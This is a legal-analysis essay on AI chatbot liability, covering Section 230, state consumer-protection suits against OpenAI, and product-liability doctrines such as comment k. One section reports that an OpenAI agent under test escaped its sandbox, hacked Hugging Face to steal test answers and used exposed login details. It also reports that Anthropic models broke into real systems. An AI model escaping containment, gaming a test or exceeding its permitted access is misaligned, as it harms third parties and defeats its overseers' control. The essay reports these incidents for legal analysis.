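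Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point that February, when the US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, that this goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content (verbs from the statute's definition), and that such output is not protected. But he offered this as an assumption while questioning a lawyer, and the court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

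Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan that Section 230 protection often survives when software extracts quotes or snippets, but that the new, personalised text a chatbot generates looks more like "authored speech". This distinction explains why *O'Kroley* helps developers so little. Google had garbled a real page in that case, whereas no page accused Mark Walters of embezzlement. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the defence that a chatbot "remixes" its training data should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it.

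A developer could argue more boldly that the chatbot itself is the other "information content provider". But the statute defines that term as a "person or entity", and software is neither in any ordinary legal sense. Volokh has also pointed out that protecting the developer of a chatbot that libels someone would leave the victim with nobody to sue. When Facebook is immune from liability for a post, the victim can at least try to find whoever wrote it.

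The case against Section 230 protection is much stronger in most chatbot injury suits. No third party wrote the reassurance that ChatGPT allegedly gave Scott Winters about his own symptoms. If ChatGPT had copied bad medical advice word for word from a named website, OpenAI would have a real chance of protection. Summaries fall between these two cases, and courts will probably have to compare each one with its source.

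Published acknowledgments can help plaintiffs answer a Section 230 defense, apart from any bearing they have on negligence or warnings. When a developer says that its model makes things up, it concedes that some of the output did not come from anyone else. OpenAI attributed the tone of the answers to its own work on the model when it said that a GPT-4o update had "skewed" toward flattery. The Model Spec is also evidence that OpenAI had a part in writing the answers.

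OpenAI can reply that the *Roommates.com* test is whether a party contributed to the illegality, and that a rule against encouraging self-harm did not contribute to a sentence encouraging it. That is a fair answer about the Spec but a weaker one about the flattery, which OpenAI traced to its own mistake. A developer also cannot rely on being unable to predict every output, because the question under the statute is who was responsible for creating the information, not who foresaw it.

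### Bills to remove the protection for AI

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act to settle the question. According to Nolan, Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked the bill, and Hawley has since argued for repealing Section 230 altogether.

If courts follow *Bouck*, the bill would change little for chatbots. It could change more for ordinary websites, because it covered any claim whose underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California decided that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). The bill might have removed that protection. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because smaller companies might withdraw useful tools rather than take the legal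 risk. She would let courts work out the details case by case.

### Claims about designs, warnings and promises

A plaintiff can also avoid Section 230 without proving who wrote the text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, the statute does not prevent liability for "activities unrelated to third-party content". Plaintiffs have therefore sued over what a company built, what it failed to tell users and what it promised them. In these cases, the company's knowledge matters again.

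The best precedent for a plaintiff who can prove the defendant knew of the danger is *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). Jane Doe had a profile on Model Mayhem, a networking site for people in the modeling industry. Two men used the site to find women, lured them to fake auditions, drugged and raped them, and filmed the rapes. Doe alleged that the site's owner already knew about the men and had not warned anyone. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the company could have warned its users without removing or editing any posts. The court did not decide whether the company had a duty to warn her.

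Later decisions have kept that exception narrow. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), an underage boy said that men he met on a dating app had assaulted him, and that the app should have warned him about child exploitation. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim. It limited *Internet Brands* to cases where the company knows of a particular conspiracy that operates independently of its publishing, so general knowledge that people misuse a platform is not enough. In *Suddeth*, Seeborg applied the same rule to Meta's failure to combat "known scams".

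That rule would fit a system card poorly. The developer uses the card to describe a flaw in its own model, and warning people about that flaw does not involve policing what other users post.

Plaintiffs making design claims rely mostly on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the case about Snapchat's speed filter. Parents alleged that Snap knew, or should have known, that young drivers believed they would earn a reward in the app for recording 100 miles per hour. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because the parents blamed the filter Snap had built, and their claim did not depend on their sons having sent anyone a message.

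In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the same court took a narrower view of which claims could proceed. Carson Bride, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after receiving abusive messages through Yolo, an anonymous messaging app. Yolo had told users that it would ban bullies and reveal their identities, but allegedly never did. The court allowed the claims based on this promise because they required Yolo only to keep it. It barred the product claims, which alleged that anonymity was a defective design and that Yolo had failed to warn of its dangers, because it thought they would ultimately hold Yolo responsible for other people's messages.

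The difference between *Lemmon* and *Yolo* matters less for a chatbot. ChatGPT's users read text from the model rather than messages from other people, so a claim that its design is dangerous isn't really about a third person's message. The same reasoning applies to the violence suits, even though a third person committed the crime, because Section 230 depends on who supplied the information. Joshi's complaint, for example, is about what ChatGPT told Ikner.

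The broken-promise theory is harder to apply to developers' publications than to Yolo's specific promise. In *Suddeth*, the contract claim failed because Meta's terms mentioned fraud prevention only as an aim. OpenAI's Model Spec looks more like Meta's terms, because it describes the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for. A false statement about existing safeguards would be easier to challenge. In July 2026 another federal judge in California allowed four states to present evidence that Meta had lied about its content moderation, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026).

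Trial courts have not applied these cases consistently. Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* covers two decisions from 2025. In the first, someone had used software for anonymous police tips to send false tips about a man, and a federal court in Rhode Island let him sue the software's maker for defective design and missing warnings. Goldman thinks this was plainly wrong, because someone other than the maker wrote the tips. In the second, *Amy v. Apple*, victims of child abuse alleged that Apple knew images of them were spreading through its products and had chosen not to build in detection software. The court cited Section 230 as one of the problems with their claims.

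Courts are also split on recommendation algorithms, which lie somewhere between hosting and writing:

| Case | Allegation | Ruling on Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (Third Circuit, 2024) | TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a 10-year-old, who died attempting it | No protection for the recommendation, which was TikTok's own expression |
| *M.P. v. Meta* (Fourth Circuit, 2025) | Facebook's algorithm helped to radicalise the gunman who killed nine people at a Charleston church | Protected, because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing |
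| *Commonwealth v. Meta* (Massachusetts, 2026) | Instagram's features exploit children's vulnerability to addiction | No protection, because the alleged harm comes from the features |

The ruling by Massachusetts's highest court is the most useful of the three for a design claim. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026), Meta argued that deciding how, when and to whom to show information is what publishers do. The court answered that Congress meant only to protect companies from liability for other people's content. It also let the state pursue a claim that Meta had misrepresented how well it kept young children off Instagram.

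Even *M.P.* gives a chatbot developer limited help, because the court protected the arrangement of posts that other people had written. A developer relying on it would first have to show that other people wrote the chatbot's answers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear *M.P.* in 2025, so the disagreement over algorithms remains.

### The defence in chatbot cases

Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on Garcia's side, told Nolan that by not raising Section 230, Character Technologies had in effect recognised that the defence was probably not valid. In August 2025 Daily Journal went further, reporting that Section 230 does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases. No court had held that. Three months later, OpenAI argued in its answer to the Raines that Section 230 bars their claims, according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT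 is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

A defendant gives up almost nothing by including a sentence about Section 230 in its answer to a complaint, and OpenAI has relied more openly on causation and misuse. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that plaintiffs and courts in the first chatbot cases had mostly focused on design, care and foreseeable risk without discussing Section 230. As of August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described the statute's application to generative AI features as unsettled in the courts.

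Suits over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, may force a ruling. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). In such cases, a user supplies both the photograph and the request, so xAI has a stronger argument than OpenAI has in *Raine* that someone else is responsible. But the fraudsters in *Bouck* also supplied the idea, and Seeborg still attributed the new material to the company whose software made it. In mid-2026, xAI was still trying to move a proposed class action over similar images from San José to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

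On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok against a trial judge's refusal to apply Section 230 in the lawsuits over social media addiction. The court reasoned that the statute provides a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals* (2026). Companies must therefore wait until the trial court has finished with the case before appealing, as explained in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a digital rights group that had supported the plaintiffs. This delay makes the defence less valuable to any company that loses on it early.

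If a federal court in California refuses to dismiss a case against an AI developer under Section 230, the developer will usually have to go through discovery before it can appeal. By then the plaintiff may have the internal test results and emails that show what the developer knew and when.

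## State suits against OpenAI: safety claims and admissions

Section 230 does not protect what a company says about its own product, so a plaintiff who sues over advertising can avoid most of the dispute over who wrote a chatbot's answers. Ten US states sued OpenAI on roughly this basis in 2026. Florida filed on June 1. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, each in its own state courts, and Texas on October 23. No court has found that OpenAI deceived anyone, and the states' accounts of ChatGPT's role in shootings and suicides are still allegations.

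The ten suits overlap too much to count as independent readings of the evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight from October 14 share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida and Texas both blame "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users" for OpenAI's rise, and both have hired the lawyer Ashley Keller. The Texas suit also has a political background. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Paxton, the state's attorney general, was running for the US Senate when he sued, with the backing of Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

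### What a state has to prove

State consumer protection statutes prohibit businesses from misleading their customers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Florida courts' test, under which a statement or omission is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment.

On this claim, Florida does not have to show that ChatGPT has a design defect, that a safer design existed or that the chatbot caused any particular death. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in federal court over a school shooting, has a harder case to prove. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that British Columbia alleges the company could have prevented the attack by warning the police, so it has to prove what would have happened after a warning.

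Florida also does not have to resolve the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product, because its statute covers the advertising of "any good or service". The First Amendment is less of an obstacle because it does not protect misleading advertisements.

These claims do little for bereaved families because Florida's statute does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, and Texas's has a similar exclusion. OpenAI may cite the exclusion against the many pages of Florida's complaint about people who died. Florida can answer that it describes the deaths to show that the advertising was false, and that it is seeking penalties and court orders under this statute.

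Florida pleaded ten counts, including negligence, defective design and failure to warn as well as fraudulent misrepresentation. The product claims raise the usual problems of defect and causation. Texas pleaded only two, one under its deceptive practices statute and one under a law on children's online safety.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI's practices are *unfair*, meaning they cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. This resembles the risk-utility test, except that a good warning can help people avoid the injury. Florida says consumers cannot avoid it because OpenAI makes "no effort to make the public aware" of the dangers. This is an overstatement, since the notice under ChatGPT's text box helped OpenAI win *Walters*, and the company announced in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. A fairer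 question is whether those efforts reached enough people.

### Knowledge and the size of the penalty

An advertisement can be deceptive even if the company believed it. But Florida can collect penalties of up to $10,000 per violation only if the violation was willful, meaning OpenAI "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A published acknowledgment of a flaw is good evidence of willfulness.

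The total depends on what counts as one violation, which Florida does not specify. If a court found ten advertisements deceptive and counted each as one violation, the maximum would be $100,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of two million users, the maximum would be $20 billion. Florida says only that ChatGPT has "millions" of users in the state.

OpenAI may care more about the court orders the states want. Texas wants a court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to block every new model in the state until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed its safeguards. Some of the October states want limits on self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show it is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A court that finds an advertisement misleading will normally order the company to stop running it. Deciding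 which models a company may release is a much larger step, and a judge might doubt that a law about honest selling goes that far.

### The statements on each side

The states quote dozens of statements by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. These are the main assurances, with the admission or fact that bears on each most closely:

| Assurance | Set against it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT has "always-on teen safety protections" (advertisement to parents) | A 2023 OpenAI report, which acknowledged that GPT-4 might give "advice on committing crimes" |
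| Safety is "core to our mission" (OpenAI's website) | OpenAI's 2025 admission that GPT-4o had "skewed" toward flattery; Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" |
| ChatGPT can help to run a 2,000-acre farm or manage a person's health (advertisements) | ChatGPT can be wrong, which the advertisements do not mention |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing (the impression OpenAI gave, according to the states) | OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, in which its agent got out of a test environment |

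The wording of the first advertisement comes from PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. This advertisement is the best target of the four because it makes a factual claim about a feature and concerns children. The admission beside it is weaker than it looks because the report describes a model from three years before the lawsuit. The report shows that OpenAI has long known about this kind of failure, but not that the protections for teenagers were failing in 2026.

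Florida does not quote the August 2025 post about long conversations, which contradicts "always-on" more directly than anything the state quotes. OpenAI could respond that it fixed the weakness before it ran the advertisement, or that "always-on" means only that a teenager cannot switch the protections off. But a parent could easily read the phrase as a promise that the protections work.

The statement about OpenAI's mission is too vague to support a claim well, since courts generally don't treat broad boasts and aims as factual promises. Altman's remark about the end of the world is even weaker evidence. He made it seven years before ChatGPT came out, about AI in general, and it has little to do with whether a homework helper is safe. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that at the announcement of the October suits, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna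 Bird, used a newer remark, in which Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. That remark is useful for a speech, but it doesn't contradict any particular promise to customers.

A broken promise about resources could be more useful, because a court can check the figures. Florida alleges that Altman pledged 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the risk of AI turning against people, and that the team got 1 to 2 percent. But breaking the promise would not prove that Altman was lying when he made it, and Florida would also have to show that ordinary customers cared how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

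On reliability, Florida cites a study in which people who used AI misdiagnosed medical conditions as often as people working alone. If the study is right, an advertisement for ChatGPT as a way to manage one's health is misleading about the benefit. But the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous, because it suggests that using AI did not make people's diagnoses worse on average.

The timing of OpenAI's admissions helps the states more than it helped the Raines. OpenAI made its clearest admissions about flattery and long conversations after Adam Raine died, but before Florida's lawyers viewed the advertisement to parents in June 2026. A state can therefore argue that OpenAI reassured people about a weakness it had already described. OpenAI may reply that much of the evidence is out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that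 all the allegations may concern the period before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is unclear whether the current version is any less dangerous, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

### How an acknowledgment can help either side

The states accuse OpenAI of both hiding dangers and making false assurances. If OpenAI has published an acknowledgment of a danger, that tends to weaken the claim that it hid the danger but strengthen the claim that its assurances were false.

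Suppose that in January a developer reports in a system card that its protections for teenagers fail in 5% of long conversations, and in March advertises to parents that the protections are always on. The test is whether the advertisement would mislead a reasonable parent, and a parent who sees it on LinkedIn has no reason to look for a system card. The developer therefore could not rely on the card to argue that it hid nothing, and the card would prove that it knew about the failures when it ran the advertisement.

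If the developer instead prints the failure rate in the advertisement, in type that people will read, a reasonable parent would not be misled and the state would probably lose. If the developer publishes the card but never advertises the protections, the state has to argue that the developer should have told parents directly, which is harder than pointing to a false sentence.

The order of events also matters. If the advertisement ran in March and the card was published in June, the card would not show what the developer knew in March, unless the developer had already run the tests by then. But if the advertisement was still running in July, the developer could no longer claim it didn't know about the weakness. A company that publishes a new weakness therefore has to check its existing marketing claims.

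Fine print does not usually prevent a misleading message from being legally deceptive. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies mailed small cheques that signed up anyone who cashed them for a paid internet service. Although the back of the cheque disclosed this, a federal appeals court found the mailing deceptive because of the overall impression it created. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought that case under federal law, but under Florida's statute, courts must give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret the federal rule.

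A system card is further from the advertisement than the back of a cheque is from the front. The notice under the text box is closer, and OpenAI can say that everyone who uses ChatGPT sees it. That argument holds for an adult user who expected perfect answers, but not for a parent who saw only the advertisement, because the notice appears on the child's screen and does not mention the teen protections.

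OpenAI responded to the October suits with both a safety claim and an admission, saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Putting the limitation next to the claim is a sensible way to avoid misleading anyone, though "no system can be perfect" gives parents no information about how or when the protections fail. OpenAI added that states should make policy for the whole industry, "not just one company". It told Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks.

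### The agent that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by itself, could hack into computer systems. The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, and the agent was not supposed to be able to reach the internet.

The agent found one by exploiting a software vulnerability. It then spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to its test. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and told the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its agent was responsible. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,000 hostile actions.

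This account comes from a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts sent Altman on August 3. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws. They demanded that it keep 11 categories of records and stop this kind of test until it could show that such tests were under control. Several demands quote OpenAI's own post about the incident. For example, OpenAI had disclosed that its models used login details they found exposed online, and the attorneys general asked for everything about those cases.

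The post made the letter easier to write, but the incident would not have stayed secret without it, because Hugging Face had found it first. The press reported other damaging details, including that an earlier agent had left notes on how future versions could escape OpenAI's controls.

Attorneys general can also demand records before they sue, which a family usually cannot do, so states depend less than private plaintiffs on what a developer chooses to publish. On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI about the incident. New York's attorney general had already served a broader subpoena in June on behalf of 42 states, asking about advertising and flattery among other things, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

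Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the August letter. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and that Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it was reviewing its "misaligned models" and had found nothing comparable to the July incident.

OpenAI's best legal argument is probably that consumer protection law covers trade, and the agent that escaped was an unreleased model under test that nobody had bought. The states can still use the incident as evidence that OpenAI tests its models less carefully than it led customers to believe. Iowa may have separately pleaded that the test itself was unlawful because a test can be dangerous without misleading any Iowans.

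Florida sued before the incident, so its complaint does not mention it. On September 28, the state asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists no ruling on the request.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the European Commission

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, disclosed four similar incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour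 misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

That admission is more candid than a bare report of the facts, and a state could quote it against any advertisement in which Anthropic called its models safe. So far, none of the ten state suits names Anthropic as a defendant. The suits are mainly about ChatGPT's effect on its users, especially children, and Florida had already started its case before adding the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's absence from the suits does not show that the states think it behaved better than OpenAI.

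Regulators concerned with the incidents themselves have treated the two companies more similarly. On October 14, the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. By then, both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

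The Commission would act under the EU's AI Act, which regulates models directly, so it would not have to find a misled customer. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers this kind of testing. The companies could therefore argue in Brussels, much as OpenAI could in Iowa, that the agents escaped before anyone had put them on the market, even though the Hugging Face systems involved were real.

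## Scholars on flaws that developers know of but cannot remove

OpenAI responded to the state lawsuits of October 2026 by saying that no system can be perfect. Developers say similar things about particular flaws. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a web page or email, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Most plaintiffs so far have been able to name a fix that somebody had already built, such as General Motors' geofencing or OpenAI's old refusal rule. Cases about flaws that developers can reduce but not eliminate are harder. The developer can argue that a product is not defective if nobody knows how to make it safer. The injured person can answer that a company that cannot make a product safe should not have sold it. American courts have accepted both arguments, about different products, and legal scholars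 disagree about which one suits AI.

### Unavoidably unsafe products

Comment k to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) covers products that are, with present knowledge, "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". Its main example is the Pasteur vaccine against rabies, which could cause serious injuries. The American Law Institute considered selling the vaccine justified because untreated rabies kills.

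The comment came out of a dispute about medicines. At the Institute's 1961 meeting, a member proposed exempting prescription drugs from strict liability, for fear that it would stifle medical research. William Prosser, the law professor who was drafting section 402A, suggested dealing with the problem in a comment instead, and the meeting voted the exemption down. Under comment k, a seller escapes strict liability if:

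- nobody knows how to make the product safe;
- the seller prepared it properly, so a contaminated batch gets no protection;
- the seller gave proper directions and warnings;
- the benefits justify the risk.

A seller does not lose this protection by admitting the danger. The comment covers products with a "known but apparently reasonable risk", and a seller who hides a known risk fails the warning condition.

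States apply comment k differently. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), a case about a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, the California Supreme Court protected the makers of all prescription drugs from strict liability for the drugs' design. The Idaho Supreme Court was stricter in *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), a vaccine case. It withheld the protection if a feasible alternative would have served the same purpose with less risk, and held that comment k does not block a negligence claim. Courts have seldom extended the comment beyond medicine.

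### Applying comment k to a language model

A developer could invoke comment k by arguing that its chatbot is useful, that nobody can stop every false answer, and that it told users so, but the comment would cover only the part of the risk that nobody can remove. In the opening hypothetical, a fix would have cut failures in long conversations from 3 in 100 to 1 in 100. A developer that shipped the model without the fix could not call all three failures unavoidable. If it had installed the fix, it would have a much stronger argument that the remaining failure was unavoidable.

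OpenAI's own research makes the argument harder for false answers. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company wrote that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. It compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (o4-mini) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
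| Newer model (GPT-5 thinking mini) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about 65 percent fewer wrong answers and two fewer correct answers per hundred questions. OpenAI also wrote that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. A model may therefore be able to avoid making up answers even though it cannot know them all. A developer can reply that the test questions were unusually hard and that few people would want a chatbot that declines half of what they ask.

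Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that fabrication is a foreseeable result of how these models work. They reduced the mechanism that weighs earlier words to a few short lists of numbers and simulated it drafting a legal brief on an unsettled question. The simulation produced six units of sound legal reasoning and then a made-up case. They stress that this is a deliberate simplification of systems with billions of parameters. If real models behave this way, the result weakens a comment k defence, because a developer that can calculate when its model will start inventing things could make it stop at that point.

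The warning condition is also hard to meet. The technical label on a prescription drug goes to a doctor, who understands it and decides whether the patient should take the drug. A system card resembles that label, but a teenager using a chatbot at home has no equivalent of the doctor. A company that builds a medical service on somebody else's model is closer to the doctor's position.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would protect developers in a different way. He worries about a "perfection tax", in which a developer pays whenever a safety guardrail fails to do what the developer intended. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, would instead ask whether the guardrail performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. He argues that consumers who are adequately warned of inherent dangers do not expect zero risk. His test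 relies heavily on warnings, which is a problem in states where a warning does not excuse a design the maker could have fixed. It also fits poorly when the victim was not the user, as with Suzanne Adams, whose son was the one talking to ChatGPT.

### Designs too dangerous to sell

The Restatement (Third) normally requires a plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. Comment e to section 2 allows an exception where a design is so dangerous, and of so little use, that the maker should be liable even if no alternative existed. Its example is an exploding cigar that sets a man's beard on fire.

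Courts rarely use this exception. In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983), a man dived into a shallow above-ground pool and his hands slid apart on its slippery vinyl floor. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a jury could find the pool defective even if no safer lining was available. The state's legislature narrowed the rule four years later. The exception is unnecessary in California, where a developer has to justify its design even if no fix exists.

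A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for work and study has far more social value than an exploding cigar, so a plaintiff who challenges the whole product will probably lose. The exception becomes more plausible if the court considers one feature at a time. Sexual role-play with 13-year-olds has little social value, and a developer that can't reliably prevent it could be liable for offering companion characters to children at all.

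Negligence law also covers the decision to sell a product. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan relies on that case to argue that releasing an AI model can itself be careless, even if the developer could not have made it safer.

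### What counts as a safer design

A language model's behaviour comes mainly from its *weights*, billions of numbers that training sets automatically. Ramakrishnan argues that developers discover these numbers more than they design them. He adds that if a plaintiff's real complaint is that the developer tested too little, asking a jury about "an alternative design" may only confuse it. He quotes Bryan Choi, a law professor who studies software, who similarly objects that product liability treats an AI system as a discrete object and plays down the human processes behind it.

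Catherine Sharkey, also of New York University, is probably the best-known advocate of product liability for AI. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, she answers that developers' choices, from cleaning the training data to testing the model, can support a product claim. Her answer is more convincing where test results exist, because a jury can compare the failure rates of two chatbots without knowing which weights caused the difference, just as it can compare two tyres without studying the chemistry of rubber. Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger without such measurements.

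The two sides in a lawsuit will also disagree about which changes would turn the product into a different one. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court remarked that adding two wheels and a cab would make a motorcycle safer, but it would no longer be a motorcycle. A later version of a chatbot that does everything the old one did is a fair comparison if the developer could have built it in time. A program that answers only geometry questions would never discuss suicide, but it is not a fair comparison because it is a different product.

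Changes to the software around the model are easier to propose because they do not require retraining. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh describes a chatbot that accused somebody of plagiarism, then withdrew the accusation as an error when asked for more detail. He suggests that a reasonable alternative design might have the software recheck its work automatically. The developer could object to the cost and delay. The second answer may also be wrong, but a plaintiff can test how often the check works.

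Ramakrishnan imagines a separate model that watches conversations with all of a company's chatbots for signs of danger but feeds nothing back into the chatbots. This monitor may not be part of anything the company sells, so a flaw in it might not be a product defect. Employees who review what the monitor flags are certainly not part of a product. A plaintiff whose best proposal is better monitoring therefore needs a negligence claim as well.

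Age checks limit who can use a model without changing the model itself. Judge Conway nevertheless counted their absence as a design choice in *Garcia*. Age checks would not have helped Stein-Erik Soelberg, who was 56. Ramakrishnan describes a comparable measure for adults who persuade a model to break its rules. The developer verifies people's identity before giving them a version with dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking. That version is still as easy to trick, but fewer people the developer has not identified can try.

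Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide by defence lawyers, expect plaintiffs to argue that a system could have slowed, escalated or qualified its advice. Choi made a related proposal for software in general in 2019. He argued that because complex code will always contain errors, courts should ask whether its maker limited the damage, much as they ask whether a car protects people in a crash. His proposal is the best answer to a developer that calls a flaw unavoidable, because the developer can still limit the harm. Even if nobody knows how to stop a chatbot from ever giving bad medical advice, its developer can have it refer serious symptoms to a doctor.

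Withholding a model is not an alternative design, because it leaves no product to compare. A plaintiff who thinks the developer should have withheld the model has to rely on comment e, California's risk-benefit test, or negligence.

### Negligence or product liability

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it covers more cases. Product liability applies to products that a company sells or distributes, and many AI dangers arise before that point. A product claim over the agent that broke into Hugging Face would have been difficult because OpenAI had not released it. Under negligence law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of care.

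He also thinks product liability focuses too much on the customer. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a manufacturer over the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their design claim because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. The same reasoning would let a developer defend a chatbot that satisfied its user but led to someone else's death.

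Negligence has its own weakness, since the plaintiff must prove what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing only that the model plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a suicide. Courts already allow this for the kinds of accidents that normally result from carelessness. His proposal would help plaintiffs who can't name a fix, but it may work badly for flaws that nobody can remove. If published tests show that every careful developer's model sometimes fails in the same way, one more failure is weak evidence that this developer was careless.

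In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), UCLA law professor Andrew Selbst doubted that negligence law could cope with AI errors, writing mainly about people who rely on AI at work. A doctor may know that a diagnostic program is wrong in 5 percent of cases but be unable to tell which ones. It is then hard to call the doctor careless for trusting a wrong answer, or to say which reasonable step would have caught it. Ramakrishnan replies to worries about opaque systems that courts can examine accident rates, company policies and the decision to release without looking inside the algorithm, just as they judge drivers without looking inside their brains. This reply works better for developers than for the doctor, who made none of the company's decisions.

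Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) considers holding developers to a professional standard, as courts do with doctors. A doctor who follows a practice that competent colleagues accept is usually not liable, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Choi thinks this could suit parts of AI work where experts disagree, although he favours strict liability while AI is still new. The danger, which Goldman also saw in *Walters*, is that the largest developers would in effect set their own standard.

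Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) proposes a model based on products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves, where regulation and lawsuits each supply information to the other. She expects regulators of medical AI to rely more on monitoring products after release, and product liability to keep producing information and deterring harm in the meantime. The comparison is least convincing for general chatbots. No expert agency has judged that ChatGPT's benefits justify its known flaws, as the FDA does for an approved drug and its side effects.

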